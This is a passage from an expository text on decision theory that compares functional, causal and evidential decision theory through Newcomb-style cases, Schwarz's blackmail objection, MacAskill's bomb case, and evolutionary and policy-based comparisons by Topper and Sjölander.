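Gibbard and Harper considered the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" in 1978. They answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Joyce developed this answer with two characters, Rachel and Irene, whom Yudkowsky discusses. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets a million. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, and she envies Irene's options. But she doesn't approve of Irene's choice, because the million was never available to Rachel and the most she could get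 was $1,000.

A gum-chewer with the gene could say much the same about people without it. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails because Rachel wishes only that she were someone who takes one box, not that she had different genes or even a particular way of thinking. Anyone who takes one box, for whatever reason, is that kind of person.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that saying Newcomb's problem punishes rational agents assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. We can say that a predictor who rewards alphabetical choosers is rewarding irrationality, because we already know that the alphabetical rule does badly almost everywhere else. EDT likewise does badly in the smoking lesion problem. They argue that FDT has no such failures, so its success can't be dismissed in this way.

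Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma fair if its outcome *depends* only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in it. In his 2018 referee's report *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz denies that this definition is neutral. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, a two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

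Yudkowsky's 2010 definition is more precise, because we can check a description of the mechanism against it. But it still doesn't resolve Rachel's objection, because she can agree that the predictor consulted only her choice and insist that its forecast is as fixed as a gene by the time she acts.

### Blackmail

In Schwarz's main case, someone has discovered an indiscretion that would ruin you and is considering blackmail. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and she prefers to leave people who won't alone, because they would expose her as a blackmailer. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation. For illustration, suppose that exposure would cost you $1,000,000, that she demands $100,000, and that she approaches 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse.

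| | If blackmailed | If left alone | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pay | −$100,000 | $0 | −$99,000 |
| People who refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

FDT compares the figures in the last column and recommends refusing. Schwarz lowers the demand to $1 and says that you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. For a $1 demand, FDT also recommends paying, unless the blackmailer approaches fewer than about one refuser in a million.

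A commenter replied that if the blackmailer never errs, an FDT agent never faces the choice, and if she sometimes errs, the bad cases are rare enough for FDT to do better overall. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought theories should be judged by their results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. CDT wins by that test, though he couldn't prove that it was the better test, either.

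Someone on LessWrong argued instead that you may be only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering, and that your decision determines whether you are hypothetical. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

His other case is the man deciding whether to have children, whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Schwarz sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here, since the father's choice is long past and nobody was predicting the son. A defender could say that the problem isn't decision-determined because its payoffs depend on another person's choice, but payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma also depend on the twin's choice. If the twin's choice counts as the agent's own because both run the same function, the father's choice may have to count as the son's.

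Schwarz also thinks we can get the advantages of FDT without changing the theory of choice. We can change what agents want. In his version of the twins' dilemma, both go to prison for one year if they stay silent and for five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own adds them together:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
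|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Confess | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so causal reasoning recommends it. Similarly, a proud causal agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, so blackmailers will rarely target her. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. This gives engineers another way to build agents that cooperate, but it doesn't help a selfish agent decide what to do.

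He also has a more technical objection. Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem of Joyce's to show that FDT is a legitimate expected utility theory. The theorem assumes that when an agent supposes she performs an act, her probabilities stay coherent and she performs the act in the situation she imagines. Supposing that a function has an output it can't have seems to violate the first condition. Blackmail cases violate the second, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing mostly imagines that nobody blackmails her, so she has nothing to refuse. If FDT has no theorem of its own, the case for it depends more on how well its followers do.

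### The bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a higher-stakes case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if it forecast that she would take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that it forecast she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

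Under both CDT and EDT, she takes the bomb's presence as given and should pay the $100. Under FDT, she sets the node for what she does on seeing the bomb, without first assuming that she has seen it. We assume that the simulation also saw a bomb, and write L for the value of her life in dollars.

- "Left": the predictor almost certainly forecast this and planted no bomb, so her expected loss is L ÷ 10²⁴.
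- "Right": the predictor almost certainly forecast this and planted a bomb, so she loses about $100.

Under FDT, she should take the left box unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶. If her life is worth $10 million, the expected loss from taking the left box is a tiny fraction of a cent.

MacAskill thinks this shows that FDT is wrong. The agent knows for certain that taking one box will kill her and taking the other will cost her $100, and he thinks that someone who knows what each act will lead to should choose the one with the best result.

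A defender of FDT replies that the story describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails. Everyone else who would take the left box finds no bomb and keeps the $100, whereas people who would take the right box almost always have to pay. Anyone choosing a policy before the prediction to get the best average outcome would choose "left". The person looking at the bomb can agree with all this and still point out that she is in the case where the policy fails.

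In 2010 Yudkowsky warned against rejecting a theory because one of its decisions looks absurd at the moment of choice. Gibbard and Harper had called it absurd to leave $1,000 behind after finding the million. Yudkowsky answered that people who judge a new theory's decisions by their current theory can never change their minds. He imagines an agent with a fault that makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. To her, choosing sensibly among four options would seem absurd. But he admits that his own report often argues from what seems foolish. Much of the case against EDT rests on the verdict that one should chew the gum, so defenders of FDT can't dismiss such verdicts only when they count against FDT.

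In practice, an agent who follows FDT would rarely choose "left", because she could hardly be so sure of the predictor's record. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thought beforehand that there was a 1 in 50,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who plants a bomb whatever people choose. The expected loss from "left" is then about $200, so under FDT she should pay the $100 instead. This makes FDT less dangerous to follow but doesn't answer MacAskill, who objects to what it recommends when the record really is that good.

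### Per situation, per agent or across a population

The two sides can agree on every figure in the blackmail table and still disagree about who does better, because they compare different things. Among people in the same situation, those who pay never do worse than those who refuse. But those who refuse do better across everything that might happen to them, because they are rarely blackmailed. The same two comparisons also give opposite results in the bomb case.

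Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. Even then, the best design depends on the environment. If someone punishes agents for using FDT and gives causal agents better options, the engineer should build a causal agent. Yudkowsky would call that environment unfair because the punishment doesn't depend on what anyone chooses, but an engineer still has to plan for it.

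Comparing whole populations brings in something else, since how well a type does may then depend on how common it is.

### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ran this kind of comparison on a computer. In the first experiment, 10,000 agents played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 and mutual defection 4, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 1. At first, a third of the agents always defected, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, a player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. With these numbers, FDT recommends cooperating with an apparent FDT agent and defecting against everyone else. The expected payoffs in the first generation were:

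| FDT agents | Defectors | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a random new type. High earners were more likely to be copied, and low earners were more likely to be removed. FDT agents came to dominate, and they also did so in six runs with random payoffs. In a run that began with a large majority of defectors, they came to dominate only because mutation kept producing new FDT agents. The accuracy of the signal mattered more than the payoffs or the starting population. When it was 60% or lower, FDT agents always defected, so they did no better than the defectors. FDT agents began to take over at about 65%.

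In a second experiment, agents faced Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, and FDT agents took over within 100 generations. When the prizes and accuracies were random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs. Topper's formulas imply that the two types of agent do equally well whenever the predictor is too inaccurate or the prize too small for FDT to recommend taking only one box.

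In the third game, each player guessed a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that all other FDT agents would guess as they did, whereas CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their calculation. In the first round, FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was the correct answer, and CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

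Topper concedes that the causal agents in this last game are rather shallow, since a real causal theorist could try to predict the others, so we can learn little about CDT from the result. The first two experiments are fairer to CDT. But the program fixed how each type would act, so evolution mostly added up payoffs that the formulas had already given. The program also had no EDT agents, who would presumably cooperate with likely twins as well. Any type that cooperated with its own kind and defected against the rest would have spread in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever its reasons. A causal theorist can accept all these results and say that evolution favours people who are disposed to act irrationally in such games.

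### Enforcing one theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. He scores a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if a policymaker enforced d on everyone.

His result that personal decision theory scores best assumes that people correctly know whatever a theory requires them to know, and that a theory affects people only through the acts it leads them to choose. He takes CDT to maximise the population's average utility instead of the agent's own. Under the same assumptions, CDT in this sense does at least as well as any theory that has everyone act alike, including EDT.

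Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and the other 40% not smoking, and that each person's utility is 1 if she does what suits her and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person does what suits her and the average is 1. But his first assumption means that each person in this example knows exactly what would happen to her either way, so it isn't surprising that no theory does better. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understood CDT as about the agent's own utility.

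In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails, because the theory people follow can also affect the prediction, perhaps through their body language or neural activity. With the usual prizes, the score is:

E(U(d)) = $1,000 × P(agent takes both) + $1,000,000 × P(predictor forecasts one box)

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT or personal decision theory, and one box under EDT if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT scores higher only if Δ is below $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.1%. This is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for a predictor that follows the agent's reasoning with probability m.

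Sjölander's result covers every theory that has everyone take one box, as long as the predictor responds in the same way to theories that recommend the same act. So although he doesn't score FDT by name, it scores as well as EDT where it recommends one box. A theory that recommends randomising can sometimes score higher than either, as one would with Neal's predictor that follows the majority of three simulations.

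Like Reena, the policymaker is asking what adopting a theory would cause, so a causal theorist can accept these scores and still take both boxes when she faces the choice herself. The scores also depend on how the predictor works. If it bases its forecasts only on age, sex and education, and doesn't revise them when people begin to choose differently, Δ is zero, and teaching everyone to take one box would cost each of them $1,000.
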